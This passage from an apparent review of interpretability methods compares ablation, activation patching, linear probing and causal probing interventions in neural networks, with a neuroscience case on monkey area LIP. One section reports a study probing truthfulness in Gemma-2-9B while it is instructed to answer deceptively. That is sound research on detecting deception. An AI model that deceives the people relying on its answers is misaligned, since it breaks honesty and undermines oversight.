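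McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in a model trained without dropout. Some researchers had suspected that dropout was responsible, because a network that often loses parts during training might develop redundant ones.

Some of the observed compensation doesn't require spare components. Late MLPs often lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. Suppose component A adds 5 to a logit and component B subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, for a total of 3. Removing A also removes the 2 that B was subtracting, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. The network seems to have made up for part of the loss, although the rule relating B's output to A's hasn't changed.

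Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is what "self-repair" really is. A single ablation can't test the idea because it compares only two states, which either a gradual response or a sudden switch could connect. They therefore varied the signal from one or two key neurons in steps, in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup on standby would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Fifty-two of these counteracted the key neurons, and the other 16 reinforced them. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

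Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that such opposition is common even when nobody intervenes. In five of the seven model families they studied, a layer's output tended to cancel part of the previous layer's. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. This fits the idea that compensation comes from existing opposition. But they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to act as backups.

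In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied those heads again. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 help to produce "Mary". Ablating all three reduces the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been offsetting part of the ablation's effect.

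The backups contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they weren't completely inactive, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test from this task responded in proportion to the signal, which favours a gradual response over a sudden switch for those seven. Their other experiments covered only true-or-false judgements, so it is too early to say that all compensation works this way.

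A truly dormant backup would be hard to find, because Gong and colleagues prove that it can look exactly like an irrelevant component in tests of one component at a time in the intact network. Suppose the either-or network had a third unit, c, that affected nothing. Ablating b alone or c alone would have no effect, but once a was ablated, ablating b would change the output and ablating c still wouldn't. Their method ranks components by how much their ablation effects grow after the main components are ablated. It ranked a known backup in GPT-2 above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

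### Unnatural states and the choice of inputs

Patrawala and colleagues found that when they removed a layer's output completely, the next layer sometimes produced part of what was missing. They caution that such extreme interventions create conditions that don't occur in training or normal use, so the next layer's response may reveal little about what it usually does.

Patching uses values that the network actually computed, but it can combine them in unnatural ways. If two units have the same value on every real input, copying only one of them from another run can make them differ. Later layers never receive that combination on real inputs, so a large change in the output might only be an effect of the unnatural combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states as a control and repeating the experiment on new prompts.

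The choice of corrupted input also determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that respond to the change of politician, but it will miss components that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, makes the stronger claim that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

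Using random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids the need to choose a second prompt, but the strength of the noise matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise, a model can still find the right answer. A patch then has little to restore. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave such choices unstated, including the replacement value and the measure of success. Two studies that seem to disagree about a component may simply have tested it differently.

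### Carrying, routing and enabling

Suppose we copy a component's activation from BERT's run on "John danced minuets across the room" into its run on the sentence about waltzes, and BERT changes its answer to "grammatical". The component might represent the word as a noun, but it might instead control which information reaches the classifier, or provide something that the computation needs whatever the word is.

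A small network shows how these roles differ. It has two stored values, v and w, and a switch, s. It outputs v when s is 1 and w when s is 0. On both the clean and corrupted inputs, v is 1 and w is 0. The switch is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so the outputs are 1 and 0. Copying s from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the clean output completely, although s only selects which value to output and carries no information about either.

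The result changes with a different corrupted input. If s stays at 1 and v drops to 0, copying v restores the output and copying s has no effect. Trying several kinds of corrupted input can therefore help distinguish a component that carries a value from one that selects it.

Now suppose the network also multiplies its output by a unit, g, that is always 1. Patching g never has any effect, because its value is the same on every input. Ablating g by setting it to zero always makes the output 0, so g appears essential, even though it carries no information about the input and only enables the rest of the network to work.

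Researchers can learn more about these roles by patching a single connection, so that the copied activation reaches only one later component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain how this can show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens A's signal. These two arrangements look the same when researchers patch whole components.

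A component that carries information from "minuets" may not carry the word's part of speech. Patching a whole component, like swapping the words in the sentence, can also change information about the word's rarity or number of tokens. To test for part of speech alone, a researcher would have to change only the part of the activation that supposedly marks a noun.

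## Do decoding and intervention agree on the same system?

Researchers can test whether a probe can find the part of an activation that a network uses by running a probe and an intervention on the same network and comparing the results. Each component has four possible outcomes: the property is decodable from it and it affects the output, only the first is true, only the second is true, or neither is true.

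A single network that counts objects produced all four. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the other tokens through attention, and the final classifier computes its answer from this token. The network had already been trained to classify photographs. Huang and Chang trained it further on three quarters of a set of 1,000 synthetic images, each containing between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles. It then counted the objects correctly in every image, including the quarter kept out of training.

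They then made pairs of images for patching. In one pair, the clean image contained a square and a rectangle, and the network answered 2. The corrupted image contained only the square, and the network answered 1. Copying the rectangle's activations into the empty place in the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. We would expect this, because the copying in effect puts the rectangle back before the network has counted.

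In the middle layers, copying the activation of the square's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square was in both images, so copying the activation should have made no difference if it described only the square. By that stage, the token must have carried something that depended on the other object. Patching the summary token changed the answer only in the final layers.

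Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. In the early layers, the probes did badly on every kind of token. In the middle layers, accuracy on the summary token rose above 90%, while the object tokens gave only a weak indication of the count. In the final layers, accuracy on the object tokens also passed 90%, but patching them in those layers had no effect.

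| Token and layers | Can a probe decode the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, early | Poorly | No |
| Object already present, middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Summary token, middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Object already present, final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Summary token, final | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, although all of them came from one trained network and one very simple task.

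### Decodable and effective

When both tests succeed, researchers can say that a component carries information about the property and that the output depends on the component. But the output may depend on other information that the component carries instead. In the final layers of the counting network, the two tests were almost guaranteed to agree, because the classifier scores each possible answer by taking a weighted sum of the summary token's activations, as a linear probe does.

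Agreement is more informative when a probe finds something that nobody built into the network. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked four language models to "Write a long story" 500 times each. Another model divided the stories into events and labelled the kind of change in each, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. Linear probes on the activations at the end of one event predicted the kinds of change in at least the next four events better than chance. For the next event, the probes also beat predictors that used only the text so far, but they did not for later events.

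Jung and colleagues then used a probe to steer the model OLMo. At every step while the model wrote, they added a fixed amount of the direction that predicted social events to its activations. This raised the share of social events in the story by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24 points. A random direction did not produce this two-way control.

The same method failed on Gemma, although its future events were at least as easy to decode. Pushing the activations either way made social events less common and often made the writing incoherent. With OLMo, Jung and colleagues succeeded only by moving the activations 16 times as far as they typically vary along that direction. They say this doesn't show that OLMo uses the direction without intervention. That may not matter to a researcher who wants more social events in a story, but one who wants to know how OLMo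 normally plans a story needs to test changes of a natural size.

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the probe may be a poor guide to which parts of the direction matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested a probe for whether a statement is true in another model, Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's whole direction from one layer changed the model's true-or-false answer on 18.1% of statements. To divide up this effect, the paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384.

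The experiment ranked these dictionary directions by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. Removing 16 directions near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe-only directions affected the probe's score much more than the shared ones did, so a researcher watching only the probe would have picked the directions with less effect on the model's answers.

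The difference between the two sets was smaller on statements that were not used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The effect also had little to do with honesty. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared directions carried information that a truth probe could use, and removing them made the model more likely to say "false" whether or not that was correct.

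### Decodable but not effective

If a probe succeeds and an intervention does nothing, the information is present, but that particular change made no difference to that output. Concluding that the network doesn't use the information requires further evidence, which the network's wiring sometimes provides. In the counting network, for example, nothing can pass from an object token to the classifier after the last layer, so any count left in that token can't affect the answer.

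The summary token in the middle layers is a harder case because a probe could decode the count from it with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing it did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers may still be writing information from the object tokens into it. If someone patches a count of 2 into the summary token during the one-object run, the object tokens still come from an image with one object, so later layers can use them to overwrite the patched count with 1.

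Overwriting the earlier count doesn't settle whether the network normally uses it. Imagine a network that estimates the count three times, once in the middle layers and twice later, and outputs the value that at least two estimates agree on. When both later estimates are right, changing the first never changes the output. But when one of the later estimates is wrong, the output depends on the first. A researcher who patched the first estimate only on easy images, where both later estimates are right, would find no effect and could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

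One way to test for overwriting would be to block later layers from writing to the summary token. If the answer then followed the patched count, overwriting would explain the original null result. But this would show only that the network can use the earlier count when later evidence is blocked. To learn whether it ever does so in normal use, researchers would need images on which the later evidence was weak or conflicting.

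The fault may also lie with the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared two ways of fitting a linear probe for a numerical property, such as a person's year of birth. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that give the smallest squared error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights. If we describe the activations by a set of uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

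w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the direction's covariance with the property, σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is 0 for ordinary least squares.

Suppose that activations vary a lot along one direction, with σ² = 4 and c = 2, and hardly at all along a second, with σ² = 0.0001 and c = 0.001. Ordinary least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.1 gives weights of 0.49 and 0.01 instead. A tiny covariance can easily arise by chance, so the second direction may have nothing to do with how the network works. And because two inputs hardly differ along it, swapping their values there changes the activation very little.

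Emneby and colleagues found this problem in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and swapped the part of the activations along a probe's direction between people born in different decades. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade. The average squared distance between the prediction and that decade was 13.7 without a swap, and still 13.7 after a swap along the ordinary probe's direction. It fell to 7.1 with the ridge probe's direction, and to 6.4 with a direction found by searching directly for the largest effect.

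The ordinary probe nevertheless had the lowest decoding error, at 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe. Part of that advantage was probably overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues measured the error on the same 8,000 prompts they had used to fit 4,096 weights. In a small transformer where they could include every possible input, the ordinary probe again decoded best, but its directions were 89.8° from those with the largest effect, compared with 28.9° for the ridge probe.

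A null intervention result with one probe is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a property, since a slightly less accurate probe might find a direction that works. But Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge probe's penalty strength to get the best intervention results, so its success doesn't show that decoding alone would have found the right direction.

### Probing the wrong property

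Probes and interventions can also disagree because they test different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models that process both images and text. For each model, they found a direction that separates its average activations for text from those for images. They removed this direction while the model answered questions without images.

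In the model Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, and raised accuracy by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic questions. Removing it at layer 20 made almost no difference to the navigation questions. But a probe on the full activations could distinguish the two kinds of question perfectly at all 32 layers, so its accuracy didn't help identify the layer where removing the direction had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that the probe could have relied on vocabulary, because one set contains words like "left" and "forward" and the other contains "and" and "or".

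The second mismatch was in BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. In the understanding pathway, the activations' position along the text–image direction alone distinguished the two kinds of question with 73% accuracy. Removing that direction did not harm performance on navigation more than on logic. This is weak evidence that the pathway plays no part, because removing 16 related directions harmed performance on both kinds of question, and more so on the control tasks. The pathway may carry spatial information in a form that researchers can't remove without damaging other abilities.

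Zhang and colleagues conclude, more boldly, that a model called Emu3 has the information needed for navigation questions but fails to use it. A probe could decode with 90.4% accuracy whether the steps ended ahead of the starting point or behind it, but the model answered only 12–18% of the questions correctly. However, the questions asked whether the steps led back to the start, and this probe used only examples that ended ahead or behind, so it didn't show that the answer was decodable. The probe also did best at the embedding layer, before the network had done much processing, so it may have used simple cues in the wording.

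Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so missing information alone doesn't explain scores of 12–18%. A model that scores this low may often fail to give a usable answer. Chameleon-7B scored only 42% on the navigation questions even before ablation, and its drop to about 14% might partly reflect the same kind of failure.

### A brain area that predicts decisions

A well-known case in neuroscience involves activity that predicts behaviour but seems not to be needed for it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to watch a moving pattern and report its direction by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the motion area MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Activity in LIP gradually rises or falls as evidence for a choice builds up, so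 many neuroscientists believed the decision was formed there.

Katz and colleagues measured how well a neuron predicted the monkey's choice by showing exactly the same pattern repeatedly. A neuron's choice probability is the chance of correctly using its firing rate to distinguish a trial on which the monkey chose left from one on which it chose right. A neuron unrelated to the choice scores 0.5. The average was 0.70 in LIP and only 0.54 in MT, so anyone following the decoder's dictum would look for the decision in LIP.

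Katz and colleagues then injected each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by 3.7%, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and did not bias the monkeys towards either side. The drug was working, because when the monkeys were free to choose either of two targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues suggested that LIP might receive signals about a decision that the brain makes elsewhere.

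They also looked for signs that other parts of the brain were compensating. Performance didn't change in a way that suggested recovery, either within or between sessions. In six more sessions, they placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP deals with, so that the LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help. Silencing again had no clear effect.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, got a different result. They silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large and analyzed the first trials after the injection separately. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of motion, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the injection less often than before.

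The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In three monkeys, the initial bias also weakened from one day's session to the next. In the fourth, Jeurissen and colleagues varied the drug dose, which could have hidden such a change. Two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of a session, so the brain had compensated in the trained task without recovering fully.

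This explains how an average over a whole session could miss a real effect. Katz and colleagues' sessions had a median of 409 trials, and a bias that lasted for only part of a session would be hard to see in the average. They checked for such fading and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that silencing a smaller area allowed faster compensation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different moving patterns.

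Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Their experiment is good evidence that LIP influences these decisions. But silencing it mainly biased the monkeys towards one side and had no consistent effect on how well they judged the evidence. LIP might only make targets on one side more attractive, in which case its gradually rising activity need not be the process that weighs the evidence.

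The effect also depends on what the monkey has to do. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, let two monkeys choose between equally rewarded targets. Silencing LIP reduced choices of the opposite side by 23–36% when the monkeys responded with their eyes, but by only 11–12% when they responded with a hand. Silencing LIP had no clear effect on eye movements to a single target, so a researcher who had tested only single targets might have concluded that LIP plays no part in choosing where to look.

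Some of the activity that predicts a choice may cause it, while the rest arrives afterwards from other areas. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. Its experiments compared choice-related signals in a visual area of four monkeys before and after silencing the neurons there. A signal that survives the silencing probably comes from elsewhere.

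An artificial network can also compensate for an ablation, but with its weights fixed, it can't relearn a task over hundreds of trials, as the monkeys may have done.

### Effective but not decodable

Intervening on a component can change the output even when a probe can decode little from it, as happened with the object tokens in the middle layers of the counting network. The researcher then knows that the network relies on something in the component, but has no good reason to say that the component represents the property the probe was trained to decode.

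One explanation is that the probe had a harder task than the patch. It had to pick the exact count from ten possibilities, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. Suppose a token encoded only whether the image contained another object. A probe could identify every image with a count of 1 but would have to guess among the nine other counts, so its accuracy would be only 20%. Copying that signal could still change the answer from 1 to 2.

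Results from images with more objects suggest that the real signal was also imprecise. One clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and its corrupted version had only the rectangle. Patching in the rectangle's activations from the clean run raised the answer from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to the correct count of 3. Also patching one of the missing squares didn't help. With four objects, patching the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 in some layers, but patching the rectangle and any two squares never raised it to 4. The tokens pushed the answer towards the clean image's count without specifying that count.

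Huang and Chang think that attention may combine partial information from many object tokens in the summary token. A probe applied to one token at a time would then miss a count that is spread across several. A probe on all the object tokens together could test this. If it succeeded, the count would be decodable after all, from a larger vehicle than the single token the researchers first tried.

A component that affects behaviour may also carry a different property from the one being decoded. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the text–image direction from the first nine layers of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on questions about the arrangement of coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7%, without harming performance on a logic task. At the layer where the direction was most important, the direction distinguished navigation questions from logic questions with only 54% accuracy. Random directions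 averaged 82.5%, because the two kinds of question use different words.

A direction can be useful without revealing which kind of question the model is answering, so this result is not paradoxical. Zhang and colleagues chose the direction because it separates text from images, and it carries information about that difference. To explain its effect on questions about objects, researchers would need to probe for properties that could help answer them, such as which object is next to which. The directions with causal effects in these models were also poor indicators of where a series of steps ended, so what they contribute is still unclear.

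### Neither

The summary token in the counting network's early layers failed both the decoding and intervention tests, probably because attention had not yet brought it much information about the objects. When a component fails both tests, researchers can say that the probe and intervention they used found nothing. To conclude that there was nothing to find, they need to show that the tests would have detected it if it had been there.

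*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tried to meet this standard. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and other researchers have decoded the final answer from activations partway through that reasoning. But reasoning often mentions several possible answers, so a probe might only be detecting the one the model is about to write, rather than a decision it has already made.

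Han and colleagues therefore looked at moments when the next answer a model would mention differed from its final answer, just before it mentioned a wrong answer and before it had mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next answer mentioned and another to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was 96.6% accurate, compared with 23.4% by chance. The second was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% by chance, a difference too small to pass the threshold they had set.

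They also replaced the activation from just before the model mentioned one answer with the activation from just before it mentioned another in the same piece of reasoning. The next mention switched to that other answer in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. The same activation could therefore be used to decode and change the next mention, but not the final answer.

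The swap's success is not very surprising, since an activation just before a word has to carry whatever later layers need to write that word. Its failure to change the final answer is less decisive than it looks, because the model still had access to the original question and its earlier reasoning and could correct a misplaced mention later. Han and colleagues did not decide in advance how small a change would count as no effect, and they describe this test as exploratory.

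To test whether the probe could detect the final answer, they added a representation of the correct answer to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the added signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% on the unaltered activations. So if the unaltered activations did carry the final answer in this form, the signal was very weak. The check can't rule out a signal in some other form.

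Another intervention failed a validation test. Han and colleagues tried to steer the model along the direction in which the probe's score for a different answer rose fastest. Before interpreting the results, they required the same kind of push to change the final answer at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers there. Elsewhere, the push changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so it had some effect on the network. But a method that can't change an answer even as the model writes it can't show that an earlier state has no influence, so they drew no conclusion from the results.

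The probing result did not hold everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, probes on another model, Qwen3-8B, beat their baselines by 63 percentage points when decoding the model's final answer, but by only 23 when decoding the next option it would mention. The final answer was decodable even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer incorrectly, the probe usually predicted that incorrect answer.

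The two experiments differed in the model, the task and the kind of probe, so Han and colleagues tried to run a matched comparison to find out which difference mattered. On the original task, several of the new probes for the next mention failed to improve during training. Han and colleagues did not take these failures as evidence that the information was missing, since a probe that has learned nothing would fail on any activations.

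## Can an intervention test what a state represents?

Patching a whole activation replaces all the information in it, so the result can't show which part of that information affected the output. Harding therefore describes interventions that change the information about one property while leaving the rest unchanged.

### Removing information and correcting a mistake

Harding proposes three criteria for representation. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to show the first, but testing the other two requires interventions. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

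To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes predict that property with less confidence but predict other properties almost as before. If the network then does worse in the expected way, it was using the information. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer might be worse, but the verb would still be singular. The intervention would probably have damaged some other information, such as the tense.

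Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Ideally, the change would affect every successful probe that decodes the information in a way the later layers plausibly could. In practice, she suggests training several probes.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with an input that the network gets wrong. The researcher then changes the activation to move the probes' predictions towards the property's true value, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activation had misrepresented the property.

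Both tests apply to BERT's supposed mistake about "John danced waltzes across the room". For the removal test, a researcher would choose sentences that BERT labels correctly and that are grammatical only if a certain word is a noun. Erasing that word's part of speech should lower the probability BERT assigns to the correct label. For the correction test, the researcher would find an activation from which probes predict that "waltzes" is a verb, change it until the probes predict "noun", and see whether the probability of "grammatical" rises.

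The removal test could show that BERT relies on information about parts of speech, but not that it misrepresented the part of speech of "waltzes". By Harding's measure, an activation carries more information the more confident a probe's prediction is, whether or not the prediction is true, so the test does not distinguish accurate activations from mistaken ones. Content, unlike a quantity of information, can be false. The correction test bears on content because it requires the researcher to specify which value the activation has, which value is true, and how replacing the first with the second should change the output.

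Repairing the error would still not be conclusive, because the change might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. A researcher could check by making the same change in "she waltzes well", where "waltzes" really is a verb. Marking it as a noun there should make BERT less likely to accept the sentence.

Harding objects to the seemingly easier method of copying the activation from "John danced minuets across the room" because it assumes that BERT represented "minuets" correctly, which is the kind of thing the test is supposed to establish. The patch shows what BERT would do with the activation from another sentence, which may differ from what it would do if it represented "waltzes" correctly.

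### Erasing the directions a probe uses

One common way to approximate the removal test starts with a linear probe. If the probe has weights w, its prediction depends on an activation x only through w·x, the weighted sum. The researcher can remove the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Now w·x′ is 0 for every input, so the probe always makes the same prediction. As *Null It Out* (2020) explains, one projection is often not enough, because several directions can each partly capture the property. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats.

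A layer with two units shows what can go wrong. The first unit marks part of speech, averaging 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns, but it is noisy. The second is 1 if a word comes straight after the subject of the sentence and −1 otherwise. Verbs usually come straight after the subject, so a probe for verbs can compensate for the noise by putting some weight on the second unit. Suppose the probe's weights are 0.8 on the first unit and 0.6 on the second.

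For a verb in the usual place, x is (1, 1) and w·x is 1.4. The projection leaves (1 − 1.12, 1 − 0.84), or (−0.12, 0.16). This removes the verb mark, but also most of the information about position. If the network then did worse, either loss could be responsible.

If the network misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, x would be about (1, −1), because the word comes after "danced" and not straight after "John". Then w·x is only 0.2, and the projection leaves (0.84, −1.12), so the verb mark is almost intact. An unchanged output would therefore not be evidence about whether the network uses parts of speech. A second projection would remove the only remaining direction, erasing both properties.

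BERT's layers have far more than two units, but Harding raises both problems for INLP in general. INLP removes only what linear probes can find, and it does nothing to protect other properties. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every round of INLP also shrinks the activations, eventually to zero.

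In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to find out which properties BERT needs to predict words. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected word prediction. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. This shows how much damage comes from removing that many directions, whatever they encode, but it wouldn't reveal the loss of position information in the example, because random directions have no special connection with the property under study.

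In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues introduced the reverse test, mnestic probing, which keeps the directions that the probes use and removes all the others. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which the right answer follows logically from certain intermediate features. If a model can still answer correctly from the remaining directions, those directions contain enough information for the task.

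Keeping only a probe's direction can mislead for the same reason as erasing it. In the two-unit layer, keeping only that direction would change the activation for "waltzes" from (1, −1) to (0.16, 0.12), which nearly erases the verb mark and reverses the position mark.

### Completeness and selectivity

Researchers can also set a property to a different value instead of erasing it. AlterRep trains the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries, for example from "singular" to "plural". Gradient-based methods use a probe with a hidden layer. They calculate which small changes to the activation would make the probe predict the chosen value, and limit how much each number in the activation can change.

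*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods on BERT. It used sentences from Wikipedia with the verb hidden, such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The methods were meant to change the information about whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural without changing the information about the noun just before the gap ("keys").

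As a check, Canby and colleagues trained separate probes on other sentences, chosen so that one noun's grammatical number did not predict the other's. These validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

Completeness (C) measures how close the validation probe's prediction for the subject comes to the intended one. If a method is meant to set the subject to plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. After erasure, the probe should give "singular" and "plural" a probability of 0.5 each. If it still gives "singular" 0.9, the prediction has moved a fifth of the way from certainty to an even split, so completeness is 0.2. Selectivity (S) measures how little the prediction for the other noun changes, with 1 meaning no change. Reliability is 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

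| Method | Type of change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | New value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | New value, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | New value, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | New value, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

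These scores are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer, and stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective.

The poor results for erasure may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. As they point out, no English sentence corresponds to an activation with the subject's number erased, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like it. A probe might still predict a number with high confidence even if the information were gone. But BERT's later layers were not trained on such activations either, so a change in their output would also be hard to interpret.

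The selectivity scores may be too high, because they cover only one other property. A method could damage the tense of the sentence without lowering its score, as long as it left the number of "keys" unchanged.

BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. At most settings, AlterRep reduced this almost to zero, so BERT nearly always chose the form that matched the false number. This is strong evidence that the output depends on the information AlterRep changed, but weaker evidence that the information was about the subject. The activations came from the position of the hidden verb, just before BERT's prediction. Since a singular subject takes a singular verb, AlterRep may have only changed which verb form BERT was about to produce. Harding accepts that if researchers can't separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

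The experiment also changed true values to false ones. A correction test would apply the same method to the 1.4% of sentences that BERT got wrong, setting the subject's number to its true value. If a probe already decoded the right number from some of those activations, those errors would need another explanation.

### Patching a learned direction

Distributed alignment search chooses a direction for its effect on the output, instead of training a probe to find it. To patch a direction v, of length 1, from input A into input B, the researcher replaces B's activation with

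x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

This gives the activation the value that A has along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The search adjusts v until the patch produces the output that a change in the chosen property should produce. To patch several directions, researchers rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates and rotate back, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

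Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch of this kind can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In their simplest example, a network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so it equals x. The first value is disconnected from the output. The second would affect the output but is 0 for every x, so they call it dormant. The output therefore normally depends only on the third value.

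Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and carried it into the dormant second unit. This makes the direction seem to be where the network stores its input, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

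Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the smallest version of GPT-2. They patched between sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and versions with the first two names swapped. Patching a direction learned in one MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. That MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the search can evidently produce an effect that did not come from training.

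A direction learned in the running total that passes between layers did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it in most cases. Without its disconnected part, it still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the running total because everything from earlier layers has to pass through it.

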